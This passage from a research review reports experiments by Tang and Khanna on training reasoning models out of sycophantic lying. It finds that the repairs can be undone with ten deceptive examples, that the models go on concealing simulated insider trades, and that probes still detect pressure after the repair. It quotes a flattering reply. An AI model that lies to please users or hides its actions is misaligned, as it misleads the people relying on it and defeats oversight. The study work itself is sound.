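NPO improved QwQ less than its low figure suggests, because most of the suspicious replies that Tang and Khanna checked kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false statement, with phrases such as "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" Two methods that act on internal representations, without any target reply, did worse. One raised QwQ's rate of endorsing falsehoods from 72.0% to 87.1%, and the other generally produced incoherent text.

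Counterfactual distillation removed nearly all the lies but also made the models more likely to ignore instructions in general. QwQ always obeyed an instruction never to use commas before the training, but only 20% of the time afterwards. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not show this damage because they contain no system prompt. PACT avoided most of the damage, and under pressure its models answered correctly about as often as they did in the neutral version. However, PACT teaches the acknowledgement from a few set phrases, so a model that mentions the user may partly be repeating a formula. Tang and Khanna did not test whether a monitor could still use these mentions to detect pressure as reliably as before.

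These results mostly concern sycophantic lying, which made up 270 of QwQ's 286 test questions and 108 of R1's 120. Tang and Khanna also tested counterfactual distillation on other lies. When a role gave the model a reason to misstate a fact, the training cut lying from 44.1% to 20.9% in QwQ and from 34.5% to 17.5% in R1. In a simulation of insider trading, it reduced illegal trades but did not make the models less likely to conceal the trades they made.

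### Ten examples to bring the lies back

The repair was easy to reverse. Tang and Khanna trained the repaired models for ten steps on the original models' deceptive replies, either to questions from the repair data or to new ones. For counterfactual distillation, the judged rate of deception was 52% after training on the repair questions and 61% to 69% after training on new ones. The table uses a simple text match instead of the judge, which gives clearly higher figures.

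| | Before | Ten familiar examples | Ten new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1, counterfactual distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| R1, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

By the same text match, the original models had lied on 71.1% and 63.1% of these questions, so ten examples restored most or all of the behaviour. This test is cleaner than the one on Qwen3-8B because the repairs had not used the deceptive replies as training targets, whereas the repaired Qwen3-8B had already been trained on the flattering replies. But the original models had written the deceptive replies, so these were probably easy for the repaired models to relearn.

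As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same ten familiar examples and tested them on questions where they had not previously lied. QwQ began lying on 44% of these questions and R1 on 31%, so the repaired models seem to have relearned faster. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the original models had already resisted pressure to lie on these questions. A fairer control would be a model that was equally knowledgeable but had never lied under pressure.

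Harmless training had little effect. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the models repaired with counterfactual distillation lied on 2.2% and 5.8% of questions. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that ordinary fine-tuning undid little of a consistency fix beyond the drift also seen in the original model.

The repair was more durable when it included simulated relearning. Ten familiar examples then raised lying to only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in R1, but 25 examples raised QwQ's rate back to 85.7%. The models repaired this way also mentioned the user in only 7% and 4% of their reasoning. Training more weights or extending the repair did not make the fix last.

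### Probes before and after the repair

There is little direct evidence of how honesty training affects a model's representations. Studies have found that error-detecting heads and cue-following circuits remain after a fix, but only for sycophancy and misleading cues, because Pandey's "lying" task did not ask the model to lie. Tang and Khanna ran the closest test so far, probing their models before and after counterfactual distillation, but they did not report the same measurements for PACT.

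They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, with and without pressure. A probe could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart with 93% to 99% accuracy after the repair, compared with 99% before. At layer 8 of 64, the direction separating them stayed close to the original model's (cosine similarity 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in R1). The main change was in the late layers. At layer 56, the pressured prompts' average position along the original direction moved from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1.

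Tang and Khanna suggest that the repair works through this late shift, which a few training steps can cancel. That would resemble the masked toy model, where a new component outweighs the old signal just before the answer. But any successful fix has to change the states near the output, and a shift visible at layer 56 may have begun much earlier. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of BCT, which has an equivalent target, came mainly from early and middle layers in two smaller models. Removing the late shift while the repaired model runs would show whether the shift prevents the lies.

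The probes also can't answer the central question because they detect pressure in the prompt rather than the decision to lie. A model should still represent that pressure after a perfect fix. Tang and Khanna trained another probe to predict which questions the original model would lie about, but its AUROC was at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1, too low to test whether any precursor of the lie survived the fix. Both models reason at length before they answer, so the decision to lie may not have formed by the end of the prompt.
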